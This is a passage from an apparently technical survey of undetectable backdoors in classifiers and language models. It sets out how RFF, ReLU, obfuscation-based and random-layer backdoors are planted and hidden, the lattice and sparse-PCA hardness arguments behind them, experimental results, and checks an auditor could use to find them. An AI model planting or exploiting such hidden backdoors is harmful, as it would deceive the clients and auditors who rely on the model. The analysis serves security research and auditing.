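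Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the size of the score always exceeds 1 divided by some fixed power of m. The attacker then makes the layers thin enough for the error to be smaller than this bound. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that the published choice of thickness is not carefully justified. It compares a power of d with a power of m, and m can be much larger than d. Thinner layers close this gap, and the proof permits them because τ can be any fixed power of 1/d.

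The assumption also can't hold for every input. The score changes continuously with the input, so it must pass through zero somewhere between an input labelled +1 and an input labelled −1. Goldwasser and colleagues allow for this. If the assumption holds only for some inputs, the backdoor works on those inputs, and the attacker could use ordinary searches for adversarial examples on inputs very close to the boundary.

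### Keeping the change small

The hardness results require a key of length about 2√d when the pattern involves all d coordinates. Such a key would change the whole input and move it more than √d, a distance within which a typical input already has a boundary. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore confine the pattern to k coordinates, which the attacker picks at random. For each g, the attacker draws these coordinates from a k-dimensional pancake distribution and fills the rest with ordinary Gaussian numbers. The key is zero outside the k coordinates and has length 2√k.

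For an input with 10,000 coordinates and k = 100, a trigger input differs from its original in 1% of the coordinates, and the distance between them is 20. With k = 10, the distance is about 6.3. In the theorem, k can be d^(1/c) for any fixed whole number c.

The smaller key is still hidden, because anyone can pad k-dimensional vectors with random Gaussian coordinates, so a detector for the padded version would also work for the k-dimensional version. But the proof then guarantees only the security of a k-dimensional problem. If the input has 10,000 coordinates and the key has 10, the guarantee is that of a 10-dimensional problem, which gives no protection against a real computer.

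The key also can't be added to every kind of input. A key of length 2√k spread over k coordinates changes each one by about 2 on average (as a root mean square), whatever k is. If an image stores its pixels as numbers between 0 and 1, a change of 2 takes any pixel out of range. The construction assumes inputs made of continuous numbers that still mean something to the model after the key is added, as Collins and colleagues note, so a yes-or-no field in a loan application would not qualify.

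### Why a detector would solve a lattice problem

The proof of undetectability has three links, and each turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another. Suppose an auditor has a program that distinguishes backdoored RFF models from honest ones with an advantage of 5%. Someone who receives m vectors, and wants to know whether they are plain Gaussians or pancakes, can use the program as follows:

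1. Take the m vectors as g₁ to gₘ.
2. Draw the phases and carry out the rest of the honest training procedure.
3. Give the finished model to the auditor's program and repeat its verdict.

The result is exactly an honest model if the vectors are plain Gaussians, and exactly a backdoored one if they are pancakes. The person running the test can therefore use the program's verdict to distinguish the two kinds of vectors with the same 5% advantage. The argument still holds if the program also receives the training data and the random numbers, since the person running the test has both and can supply them.

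The next step is to show that a program that recognises pancakes can also solve CLWE. Given a collection of pairs (y, z), one keeps only the y from each pair whose z is close to 1/2. These vectors are pancakes if z followed the secret pattern, and plain Gaussians if z had nothing to do with y, so the program can tell which kind of pairs they came from.

Bruna and colleagues supplied the link from CLWE to lattices. Every lattice L has a dual lattice, which consists of all the points whose inner product with every point of L is a whole number. Suppose someone knows a target t that lies near a dual lattice point v and wants to find the offset w = t − v. They take a random point y of L and compute

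⟨y, t⟩ = ⟨y, v⟩ + ⟨y, w⟩.

The term ⟨y, v⟩ is a whole number, so ⟨y, t⟩ and ⟨y, w⟩ have the same fractional part. After rescaling and added noise, y and this fractional part form a CLWE pair whose secret direction is the direction of w. A program that solves CLWE can therefore find w, and therefore the nearest dual lattice point. Bruna and colleagues show that this works even if the program can only distinguish CLWE pairs from random ones.

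Oded Regev's 2005 quantum algorithm uses the ability to find nearest dual points to produce shorter points of L. Repeating the two steps eventually produces points short enough to solve the original lattice problem approximately. Each quantum step loses a factor of √n for a lattice in n dimensions, so γ must be at least 2√n to compensate. The key's length comes from this requirement.

The guarantee is worst-case because an efficient detector for typical backdoored models would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the underlying problem on every lattice, even the hardest ones.

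### Why standard statistical tests fail

The reduction covers every efficient test, but it doesn't explain why any particular test fails. Bruna and colleagues also studied two families of tests directly.

Spectral tests, such as the one Tran and colleagues used on poisoned training data, look for directions in which data vary unusually much or little. The layers' variance along the key does differ from 1, but the difference shrinks exponentially with γ². For a key with 10 nonzero coordinates and length 2√10, the formula in Bruna and colleagues' proof gives a difference of about 10⁻³³⁹, while a variance estimated from 1,200 vectors is typically off by about 4%. A spectral test would need exponentially many vectors to find the key, and the model contains only m.

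Statistical-query algorithms are a broader family that includes many standard learning methods. They have no access to individual data points, and each query returns the average of some function over the data, correct to within a stated tolerance. Bruna and colleagues proved, without any unproven assumption, that such algorithms need exponentially many queries to detect pancakes when γ is around √n, even if the tolerance is exponentially small. A space of n dimensions has exponentially many directions that are at least 45 degrees apart. Pancakes stacked along two such directions are almost uncorrelated, so a single average can rule out only a tiny share of the possible keys.

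### How far the hardness assumption reaches

A bound on statistical queries is not a bound on all algorithms, and CLWE itself shows why. If the layers have no thickness at all, so that β = 0, an efficient algorithm finds the secret direction. It uses the LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982 for finding fairly short vectors in lattices. Bruna and colleagues apply it in these steps:

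1. Take n + 1 pairs (y, z), and use LLL to find whole-number multiples of the vectors y that almost cancel when added together.
2. Add up the same multiples of the numbers z. Because the combined vector is so short, its product with the secret is far below 1/2, and the "mod 1" no longer hides anything. The result is an ordinary linear equation for the secret direction.
3. Repeat until there are n such equations, and solve them.

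The multiples can be enormous, and they enlarge any error in z by the same factor, so the attack works only if the noise is zero or exponentially small. In *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) refined the attack for the closely related task of learning a single cosine function from examples. Their version needs only n + 1 samples and tolerates noise up to roughly exp(−n³), ignoring logarithmic factors. It succeeds in a setting where earlier work had shown that statistical-query and gradient-based methods fail. Song and colleagues also proved that the same task is as hard as the lattice problems when the noise is at least a fixed power of 1/n.

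An attacker can make the label flip more reliably by using thinner layers, but LLL could recover the key if the layers were exponentially thin. The RFF construction uses layers whose thickness is a fixed power of 1/k, which the hardness proof covers.

The original reduction was also quantum, so it showed only that a detector would yield a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. If such an algorithm existed, lattice problems could still be hard for ordinary computers, but the proof would no longer show that the backdoor is undetectable. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) removed this limitation by giving a direct, non-quantum reduction from learning with errors (LWE), the older problem on which CLWE is modelled. LWE is the problem of solving a set of linear equations in whole numbers, modulo some q, when a small error has been added to each.

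Combined with earlier work, their reduction shows that an efficient CLWE solver would give an efficient algorithm for a lattice problem on an ordinary computer. But the reduction loses dimensions, and shows only that CLWE in n dimensions is at least as hard as a lattice problem in √n dimensions. For a 10,000-dimensional CLWE problem, the lattice problem would have 100 dimensions. This makes no difference to an asymptotic theorem, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how large a particular model must be.

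Gupte and colleagues also proved hardness for secrets with few nonzero coordinates. If LWE is hard even for algorithms that run in slightly less than exponential time, as many cryptographers believe, CLWE remains hard for γ only a little above √(log n). The key could then be far shorter than a fixed root of d. It couldn't be much shorter than this γ allows, because the spectral test takes about exp(γ²) time, which becomes polynomial once γ falls to √(log n).

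Other cryptographic work also depends on Gaussian pancakes being hard to detect. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) mentions public-key encryption schemes and proofs that certain learning tasks are hard. An efficient detection method would undermine these along with the backdoor. But CLWE dates only from 2020, and most of the confidence in it comes from its link to older problems rather than from long experience of attacks on it.

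### The 2026 implementation

In September 2026, Collins and colleagues reported that planting the RFF backdoor doesn't take specialised cryptographic software. They built it with NumPy and SciPy, two standard Python libraries for numerical work.

The main experiment used inputs with 64 coordinates, a key with 10 nonzero coordinates, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored model classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for an honestly trained model. Adding the real key flipped 86.9% of the labels, and adding a random fake key flipped 48.9%.

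Under the theorem, the key should flip the label of every input that is not too near the boundary, so 86.9% is low. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to the thickness of the layers. Their program had made the layers as thick as one of the proof's conditions allowed, with τ = 0.1. The bound on the error in the score, τ√m, was then about 3.5, which is too large to guarantee a flip. With τ = 0.001 the bound fell to about 0.035, and the real key flipped 99.8% or 99.9% of labels, depending on the method used to draw the vectors. The fake key's rate stayed between 48.8% and 50%.

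Collins and colleagues compared backdoored and honest models with six statistical tests. Three examined the vectors g: two checked whether the numbers followed a Gaussian distribution, and the third counted directions with unusual variance. The other three compared the models' behaviour on ordinary inputs, looking at the distribution of scores, the share of each label, and the spread of confidence. None of the six found a difference at the 5% significance level, with either thickness. The researchers then repeated one test of the vectors and one of the behaviour in ten settings, with 64 to 128 coordinates and keys with 5 to 40 nonzero coordinates. Neither test found a difference.

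These results provide little evidence about whether the backdoor is hard to detect. Collins and colleagues chose the dimensions for convenience and warn against treating them as cryptographically meaningful. In their smallest setting, the key involves 5 of 64 coordinates. There are only about 7.6 million possible sets of 5, so an auditor could try them all, running a five-dimensional search for the key in each.

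The tests are also the wrong kind, because they are fixed in advance and none of them searches for a key. They would almost certainly have given the same results for layers with no thickness, since the variance along the key and the distribution of individual numbers would still have looked normal. Yet LLL recovers the secret efficiently in that case, so a backdoor can pass all six tests and still be easy to find.

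Collins and colleagues tried to check that their tests were sensitive enough by comparing two honest models. The tests found no difference there either, but this comparison measures their false-alarm rate, not their sensitivity. Measuring sensitivity would require running the tests on a model with a backdoor they should detect.

They also expected detection to become easier as the key covered a larger share of the coordinates, and were reassured when they found no such trend. The 2022 proof suggests that detection should instead become harder, because a key with more nonzero coordinates hides a higher-dimensional problem.

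The experiment does show that the mechanism works as described and that someone with ordinary programming skills can build it. It also confirms that routine statistics miss it, as expected from Bruna and colleagues' analysis.

### What the key adds

The fake key's result suggests a limit on what the RFF backdoor achieves. The following calculation is in neither paper but uses only their definitions.

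Take an honestly trained RFF model and two inputs at a distance r from each other. Over the random choice of g and b, the correlation between a feature's values at the two inputs is

exp(−2π²r²).

This function is the Gaussian kernel, which RFF was designed to approximate. The correlation is 0.82 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.007 at a distance of 0.5. At 6.3, the length of the key with 10 nonzero coordinates, the correlation is about 10⁻³⁴³.

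A random shift of that length moves each cosine through several full periods. The new features are almost unrelated to the old ones, and the new score is about as likely to be positive as negative, however the weights were trained. So anyone can flip about half of all labels in an honest RFF model by adding a random vector of the same length as the key. Someone who can query the model would need two attempts on average to flip a given label. The measured rate of 48.9% for the fake key is consistent with this.

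The real key changes the correlation from almost zero to almost −1, which turns an even chance of flipping a decision into near certainty. This is still valuable to a dishonest provider, because Snoogle's customers could submit one application and be almost sure of the outcome without first testing anything on the bank's model. The same vector would also work for all of them. A random shift that flips the decision on one application has only an even chance of flipping the next, so finding one that works on 20 given applications would take about a million attempts.

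The attacker can't avoid this by using a shorter key. In the spectral test's formula, the excess variance along a key of length γ is about 8π²γ² times the correlation at distance γ. A key short enough to leave an honest model's features noticeably correlated would therefore also leave noticeable excess variance, which a spectral test could find given enough features. It wouldn't help if the client asked for vectors g with a larger variance, either. The key could then be shorter, but the honest model would become proportionally more sensitive to random shifts.

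This weakens two of Goldwasser and colleagues' points. They contrast the small size of the key with natural adversarial examples, but in RFF models as they define them, random shifts much shorter than the key change many labels. Their argument against robustness certifiers that read the weights holds only if honest models have no adversarial examples within the key's length. Honest RFF models have many, so a sound certifier would reject them with or without a backdoor. Neither problem affects the proof that nobody can detect the planted key.

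### How one trigger input gives the key away

Because Activate adds the same vector to every input, one original and its trigger version are enough to recover the key:

bk = x′ − x.

A customer who kept both versions of an application could copy the backdoor without seeing the model or understanding how it works.

The same subtraction would give an auditor proof of tampering. Knowing bk, the auditor can compute ⟨g, bk⟩ for every vector g in the model. About 2% of these values would fall within 0.01 of a half-integer in an honest model, compared with nearly all of them in a backdoored model with thin layers.

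Even without a leaked pair, the provider takes a risk each time someone uses the key. Collins and colleagues point out that if the model's operator logs inputs, the same offset might appear repeatedly in otherwise unrelated entries.

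## Does the version for ReLU networks hold up as well?

Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a white-box backdoor for ReLU networks, which are far more common than networks of cosine features. They describe it in an appendix, with a proof sketch instead of a full proof, and say they "make no effort to optimize" it. It doesn't hold up as well as the RFF version. With the parameters in the appendix, an auditor can find the backdoor with a simple check of the weights. Other parameters make it harder to find, but then the key works little better than a random change to the input.

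### Extra variance along a secret direction

The honest network has one hidden layer of m units. Each unit has its own vector g of d weights, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. For an input x, the unit outputs ⟨g, x⟩ if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network averages the m outputs and returns +1 if the average is above a threshold τ, and −1 otherwise. Training sets only the threshold.

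The attacker picks a secret direction ν, which is a vector of length 1 with only k nonzero coordinates, and draws each g from

N(0, I + θννᵀ).

This is a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 + θ along ν and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to ν. θ, which is between 0 and 1, controls the strength of the hidden pattern. The attacker then sets the threshold in the usual way.

To make a trigger input, Activate adds λν to the original, for a number λ that the attacker chooses. Each unit's inner product changes by λ⟨g, ν⟩, positive for about half the units and negative for the rest. Across the network, the increases in output outweigh the decreases because a ReLU never outputs less than zero. If a unit's inner product is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its average output is σ/√(2π). Adding λν increases σ and so raises the network's average output, which passes the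 threshold if λ is large enough.

The key holder can turn −1 into +1 but not the reverse, because subtracting λν spreads out the inner products just as much as adding it, and so also raises the average. This would still suit Snoogle if +1 means "approve". As in the RFF construction, a single trigger input and its original reveal the secret direction.

### Sparse PCA and planted clique

An auditor who wants to find this backdoor faces the sparse PCA problem. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which data vary most. In the sparse version, the auditor receives vectors and must decide whether they are plain Gaussians or have slightly more variance along a secret direction that involves few coordinates. With unlimited time, the auditor could check every possible set of coordinates, but there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 coordinates out of 10,000.

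The evidence that no shortcut exists comes from the planted clique problem, which is about graphs. In a random graph on N points, a coin toss decides whether each pair is joined. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another. For N = 10,000, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 27 points. The planted clique problem is to tell whether someone has secretly picked K points and joined them all to one another. A brute-force search can do this once K is comfortably above 27, but the known efficient algorithms need K to be around √N, which is 100 here. The planted clique conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can detect much smaller planted cliques.

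Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, showed how to turn such a graph into data:

1. Choose two separate sets of points from the graph.
2. Make one vector for each point in the first set, with one coordinate for each point in the second. The coordinate is +1 if the two points are joined and −1 if they aren't.
3. Multiply each vector by +1 or −1 at random.

Without a planted clique, every coordinate is an independent coin toss. If there is a clique, each clique member's vector has the same value in all the clique's coordinates. This raises the variance along the direction made up of those coordinates, so an efficient test for sparse PCA would also detect planted cliques.

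These vectors contain only +1 and −1, so the argument rules out only tests that must also work on non-Gaussian data. Brennan and Bresler (2019) proved hardness for Gaussian data in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, which the 2022 appendix cites for its hardness claim. They also found that if the secret direction is very sparse, sparse PCA stays equally hard even if planted clique is much easier than conjectured.

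### Checking the published parameters

Whether sparse PCA is hard depends on θ. Apart from logarithmic factors, Berthet and Rigollet and Brennan and Bresler place the border at

θ ≈ k/√m.

Efficient tests succeed above the border, and the hardness results apply below it. The secret direction spreads its extra variance over k coordinates, so it changes the variance of each one by about θ/k. At the border, this change equals the error in estimating a variance from m vectors, which is roughly 1/√m.

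The 2022 appendix claims hardness for m proportional to d, k at most √d, and θ up to a constant. The claim can't be right for a constant θ when k is much smaller than √d. The calculations below are not in the paper, but use only its definitions.

With d = m = 10,000, k = 10 and θ = 1, the border is at 0.1, so θ is ten times too large. If the secret direction weights its 10 coordinates equally, each has variance 1.1 instead of 1. The auditor estimates each coordinate's variance from the 10,000 units, with a standard error of √(2/10,000), or about 0.014, so the secret coordinates stand out by about seven standard errors. An auditor who flags every coordinate more than five standard errors above 1 would find nine or ten of the secret ones. In an honest network, the chance of flagging even one of the 10,000 coordinates is below 1%. Weighting the secret coordinates unequally doesn't help the attacker,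 because the one with the largest weight would then stand out even more.

This check works on a network of this size, needs only the squares of the weights, and also reveals which coordinates the key uses. Berthet and Rigollet prove that a more elaborate efficient test works above the same border, but the constant in their theorem is too large for the guarantee to apply to this network.

The best case for the appendix is k = 100, the largest value it allows for d = 10,000. Each secret coordinate then has a variance of 1.01, which the check would miss, and θ = 1 lies at the border. But the appendix's formal claim about the backdoor requires k to grow as a power of d with an exponent below 1/2. Then k/√m shrinks towards zero as the network grows, so any constant θ eventually exceeds the border.

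The attacker can avoid the check by making θ smaller. The phrase "up to a constant" allows this, and for a small enough θ the hardness claim agrees with the literature. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse PCA to hide backdoors in pre-trained networks. It assumes hardness only when θ is much smaller than k√(log d/m), which is about 0.3 in the example. It doesn't present this condition as a correction to the 2022 parameters.

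A smaller θ makes the trigger larger, though, because the formal claim requires λ > 1/θ. The claim concerns inputs of length 1, but with θ below 0.1, the trigger must move them by more than 10. Even with θ = 1, the change must be longer than the input. According to the text of the appendix, the change is at most 1, which contradicts the claim.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one for RFF, even when θ is well below the border. Undetectability requires a negligible advantage, but hardness results based on planted clique show only that the advantage tends to zero, possibly slowly. An auditor can gain a small advantage by adding up the squares of all the weights. For d = m = 10,000 and θ = 0.1, the backdoor raises this total by 1,000 on average, while its random variation is about 14,000. The resulting advantage of about 0.03 is nearly useless for judging one network. But with about 2,200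 networks from the same provider, the auditor could tell whether the provider plants backdoors, with an error rate of 5%. The advantage shrinks only in proportion to θ, so it can't become negligible unless the trigger grows faster than any polynomial.

### What the secret direction adds

A long enough change to the input also moves an honest network past its threshold. For an honest network, the standard deviation of the inner products is the length of the input, so the average output is about

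‖x‖/√(2π).

For inputs of length 1, the average is 0.40. Adding a vector of length 2 in a random direction increases the input's length to about √5, which raises the average to 0.89 even without a backdoor.

| Average output for an input of length 1, with d = m = 10,000 | θ = 1 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After adding a random vector of length 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| After adding the key with λ = 2 | 1.20 | 0.93 |

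The key raises the average more than a random vector does, but this matters only if the threshold lies between the two resulting averages. With θ = 1, a threshold of 1 would do so, and the proof sketch allows thresholds up to about 1, but the network would then output −1 for practically every ordinary input of length 1. It can sort such inputs into two categories only if the threshold is close to 0.40, because their averages typically differ by only about 0.006. A random vector of length 0.5 raises the average by about 0.05, enough to turn almost any −1 into +1.

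This does not show up in the proof sketch because the sketch uses a loose bound. The sketch gives a lower bound of λθ on the standard deviation after adding the key, which suggests that the trigger depends on the hidden pattern. But the standard deviation is at least about λ even when θ is zero, so the same reasoning would also imply that an honest network has the backdoor.

A change along the secret direction can be shorter than a random change by a factor of √(1 + θ) and still reach the same average. This makes it 29% shorter when θ = 1, but only 5% shorter when θ = 0.1. The secret direction therefore helps most when θ is large, which is also when an auditor can easily find it.

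Other ways of raising the average need neither the key nor luck. Multiplying every coordinate of the input by 1.05 multiplies the average by exactly 1.05, because each ReLU's output grows in proportion to its input. Someone who can read the weights can raise the average more by adding up the weight vectors of all the units that respond to the input and moving the input in that direction. In the 10,000-unit example, a move of 0.05 raises the average by about 0.04, roughly seven times the typical difference between inputs. The published claim requires a key at least 20 times as long as that move.

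### Van Harskamp's implementations

Van Harskamp programmed both white-box constructions in 2025, along with two versions of the signature backdoor. The white-box models classified points as inside or outside a circle. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over 10 runs with 2,000 inputs.

| Model and inputs | RFF | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model, ordinary inputs | 99.36% | 54.62% |
| Backdoored model, ordinary inputs | 99.31% | 52.83% |
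| Backdoored model, trigger inputs | 6.62% | 45.30% |
| Backdoored model, inputs with random noise | 50.19% | 43.38% |

The RFF backdoor clearly worked, and random noise flipped about half the labels, as it did in Collins and colleagues' experiment. The ReLU results are weak evidence about the backdoor, because the honest model was barely better than guessing and random noise reduced accuracy slightly more than the key did. Van Harskamp calls the model "borderline unusable" and says its poor performance makes the backdoor's effectiveness difficult to show.

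Accuracy is also the wrong measure for a one-way backdoor. If the key turned every answer into +1, accuracy would equal the share of points whose correct label was +1. So if about 45% of the points had that label, the measured 45.30% could mean that the key worked every time. The similar result for random noise would then fit the calculation that any large change has the same effect. A better test would count how many −1 answers became +1, both with the key and with random vectors of the same length.

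The low accuracy of the honest model is puzzling. A network whose average output is proportional to the length of the input should be very good at separating points inside a circle from points outside it, if the circle is centred on the origin and the network has enough units. The thesis doesn't say where the circle was centred, but if it was centred on the origin, the program may contain an error.

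Van Harskamp didn't run any detection tests on the white-box models and relies on the 2022 proofs for their undetectability. Those proofs give no useful guarantee for a task with two-dimensional inputs, where an auditor could see the pattern by plotting the weights. The RFF program also doesn't sample from the published distribution. To save time, it draws ordinary Gaussian vectors and moves each one to the nearest layer, whereas the 2022 method keeps only vectors that already lie close to a layer. By a standard formula for rounded data, moving the vectors raises the variance along a key of length L by about 1/(12L²). For a key of length 6.3, that is 0.002, compared with about 10⁻³³⁹ for the correct distribution. A few thousand features wouldn't be enough to detect the difference, but the hardness proof no longer applies to the model.

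The second version of the signature backdoor was meant to be less conspicuous than the first, which used a separate verifier. It used a signature scheme called Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, whose verification consists mostly of matrix operations. Its hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short string for the key holder to sign, was built as a neural network. The original language model took 0.49 seconds to process a batch of sentence pairs, and the first backdoored version took 0.46 seconds, so the verifier added no noticeable delay. The second version took 3.24 seconds, including 2.22 seconds for the hash network.

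The hash network may also be the weakest part of its security. If two messages have the same hash, a signature on one is valid for the other, so an observer could reuse it. Van Harskamp found that the published 2007 design made such collisions easy to construct, then fixed the problem by excluding certain values. Tests suggested that the repaired version behaved as intended, but there is no proof that it resists collisions.

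## Can white-box undetectability be achieved in deep networks?

Both white-box constructions from 2022 apply to networks with a single hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. Modern classifiers have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all of them. Between 2024 and 2026, four groups tried to extend white-box undetectability to deep networks. Three have proofs, but each proof compares the backdoored model with something other than an ordinary, honestly trained network. The fourth group does compare it with such a network, but has a conjecture instead of a proof.

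### The missing clean baseline

The 2022 white-box proofs work because the honest hidden weights come from a known Gaussian distribution, so vectors from a hard problem can take their place. Trained weights don't allow this substitution. They also follow a distribution, because different random starts give different weights, and anyone with enough computing power can sample from it, but nobody has a formula for it. Nobody knows how to build a hard problem into a trained layer so that the layer looks exactly like an honestly trained one, either.

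Adding a backdoor to a finished model raises a further difficulty, because the starting point is one fixed set of weights rather than a distribution. Before proving undetectability, the researcher has to specify which clean models the backdoored one should resemble. One option is to change the honest procedure so that its output has a known structure. Another is to invent a reference distribution around the finished model.

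### Obfuscated networks

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is hard to understand. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can hide everything about every program, and they proposed a weaker standard called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator meets this standard if, for any two circuits of the same size that give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which one it started from.

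The signature backdoor fails against someone who reads the weights only because they can see the verifier, so obfuscation is a natural remedy to consider. Goldwasser and colleagues thought it insufficient on its own, because a client who had ordered an ordinary network would notice the obfuscation. The guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) also covers only circuits that behave identically, whereas a backdoored classifier behaves differently from a clean one on trigger inputs.

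In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) address the first problem by changing the honest procedure. Their honest provider trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a neural network, so the clean model is as unreadable as the backdoored one. They argue that a firm might want to obfuscate its models anyway, to protect sensitive information in them.

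The gap in the guarantee closes with the help of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. The argument moves from the clean model to the backdoored one in two steps:

1. Add a hidden branch that runs only if part of the input is a seed that the generator stretches into a fixed string s, and choose s at random. If the generator turns 128 bits into 256, the chance that any seed produces s is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The branch is almost certainly dead, so the classifier behaves as before, and iO hides the addition.
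2. Replace s with a string that the generator produces from a seed known to the attacker. The attacker can now use the branch, and the security of the generator hides the replacement.

To detect the backdoor, someone would have to notice one of these changes, which would mean breaking either the obfuscation or the generator. If the branch also requires a valid signature, people who see trigger inputs can't make new ones. The backdoor would then be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination that Goldwasser and colleagues had left open for natural training procedures.

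Whether this settles their question depends on whether an obfuscated network counts as natural. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them contrived. They add that indistinguishability obfuscation is believed to exist under well-founded assumptions, but that known versions are far too inefficient for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues did not demonstrate their method on a real network. A client can also avoid this kind of backdoor by refusing obfuscated models.

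### Undetectable even with unlimited computing time

The backdoors described so far are computationally undetectable, meaning they are hidden only from auditors with limited computing time. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the honest and backdoored distributions are so close that even an auditor with unlimited time can barely tell them apart. Total variation distance measures this closeness. It is the largest advantage any distinguisher can achieve, however long it runs, so a faster algorithm or a failed hardness assumption can't increase it.

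Bogdanov and colleagues prove statistical undetectability for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and training leaves them alone.
- Training can change the later layers freely, as long as they neither shrink nor stretch distances too much.
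- Inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

A random first layer of this kind is plausible. Random matrices roughly preserve the distances between data points, so researchers already use them to compress data before further processing.

The backdoor key is a vector z, made up only of +1s and −1s, for which every entry of Az is close to zero. To use it, the key holder adds z to an input x. This changes every coordinate by 1, but

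A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

The later layers receive almost the same numbers as before, so the output hardly changes.

This backdoor gives the key holder two different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, which could cause false matches or missed differences in a security system. Snoogle's customers wanted the opposite effect, one that turns a rejection into an approval, and this backdoor can't provide it. A change of one brightness level per pixel is invisible, so Bogdanov and colleagues added a larger multiple of z in their demonstration.

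#### Why the key is hidden

Vectors like z also exist in honestly generated matrices. With a single row, finding one means splitting n random numbers into two groups with almost equal sums. There are 2ⁿ ways to split them, and a few come extremely close to balancing. With m rows, the same split must balance every row at once. The best achievable imbalance, relative to that of a random split, is about 2^(−n/m). For n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is about 10⁻³⁰. The best efficient algorithm that Bogdanov and colleagues cite reaches about √(m/n), which is 0.1, ignoring constants.

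An attacker who chooses z first and then draws a matrix to fit it will favour some matrices over others. The probability of each matrix changes in proportion to N, the number of sign vectors that would work as keys for it. If N were the same for every matrix, the attacker's distribution would be identical to the honest one. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that N varies little, in the sense that

E[N²] ≤ (1 + o(1)) · E[N]².

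E is the average over honest matrices, and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows relative to m. The total variation distance is therefore at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

This part of the proof needs no hardness assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues use one only to show that the key gives its holder an advantage. If someone without the key could efficiently find two inputs with outputs nearly as close, they could also solve lattice problems that are believed to be hard in the worst case.

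In the RFF construction, by contrast, a lattice assumption hides the key, but outsiders can do much of what the key allows. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a random shift flips about half of all labels.

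They therefore measure the strength of a backdoor directly. They take the smallest distance between two outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, and divide it by the largest distance that the key holder ever gets. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder an advantage. For a network of depth d, the theorem guarantees a strength of roughly

αᵈ · 2^(n/m) / (γ^(d−1) · √(nm)).

γ limits how unevenly a later layer can stretch distances in different directions. The network uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small number α instead of replacing them with zero. With n = 10,000, m = 100, ten layers, α = 0.01 and γ = 1, the strength is about 10⁷, again ignoring constants.

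#### Where the guarantee is weak

The advantage is not negligible, so the construction does not meet the 2022 definition of white-box undetectability. Each row of a backdoored matrix has almost no component along z, so its weights are slightly too small. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that an auditor can exploit this by summing the squares of all the first-layer weights. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the total is about 100 too low, while its random variation is about 1,400. This gives an advantage of about 0.03, the same as in the earlier ReLU example. Unlike the 2022 guarantee, this one holds even against auditors with unlimited computing time, but it allows them a larger advantage.

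The second condition also excludes ordinary classifiers. A network that sorts images into ten categories must compress its data to ten numbers at the end, and a compressing layer maps many different inputs to the same output. The key would still work and be just as well hidden, but the proof that outsiders can't do the same would fail. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore tested a network that produces embeddings, lists of numbers that represent images for later use.

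They trained a network whose first layer had m = 256 and n = 784 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. A linear classifier applied to the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the random first layer didn't prevent useful learning. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% after they rescaled the pixels to leave room for the key.

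They did not estimate the total variation distance for this network, and their theorem provides little information about a network this small. Since n/m is only about 3, the formula for the strength gives 0.02, which the factors for the later layers reduce further. An auditor who added up the squared weights of one model would have an advantage of about 0.16, meaning they would answer correctly 58% of the time.

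Tests of a single random layer gave a much greater strength. With n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, the length of Az for the planted key was between 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best of three search algorithms reached lengths of only 0.03 to 0.13, which are hundreds of millions of times larger.

But keys this strong fall outside the statistical guarantee. In an honest matrix with m = 30, the expected number of sign vectors that do as well as the planted key is below 10⁻²⁸⁰, so an auditor with unlimited time could try all 2¹⁰⁰ sign vectors and be practically certain whether a key was planted. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that very strong keys lose the guarantee, and suggest, without proof, that finding them might still be computationally hard. A fourth algorithm they tried, the lattice algorithm LLL, gives some reason for caution. LLL breaks CLWE without noise, and it also recovers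 a planted key that is too strong. They expect rounding errors to stop it once n exceeds 50, but LLL can also run in exact arithmetic, which avoids them.

As in the RFF construction, anyone who has one altered input and its original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov and colleagues see a legitimate use for the key, z: a developer could later publish it to prove that they trained the model. Anyone could check the claim with two queries, by comparing the model's outputs for z and for an input of all zeros.

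### Pre-trained classifiers with added noise

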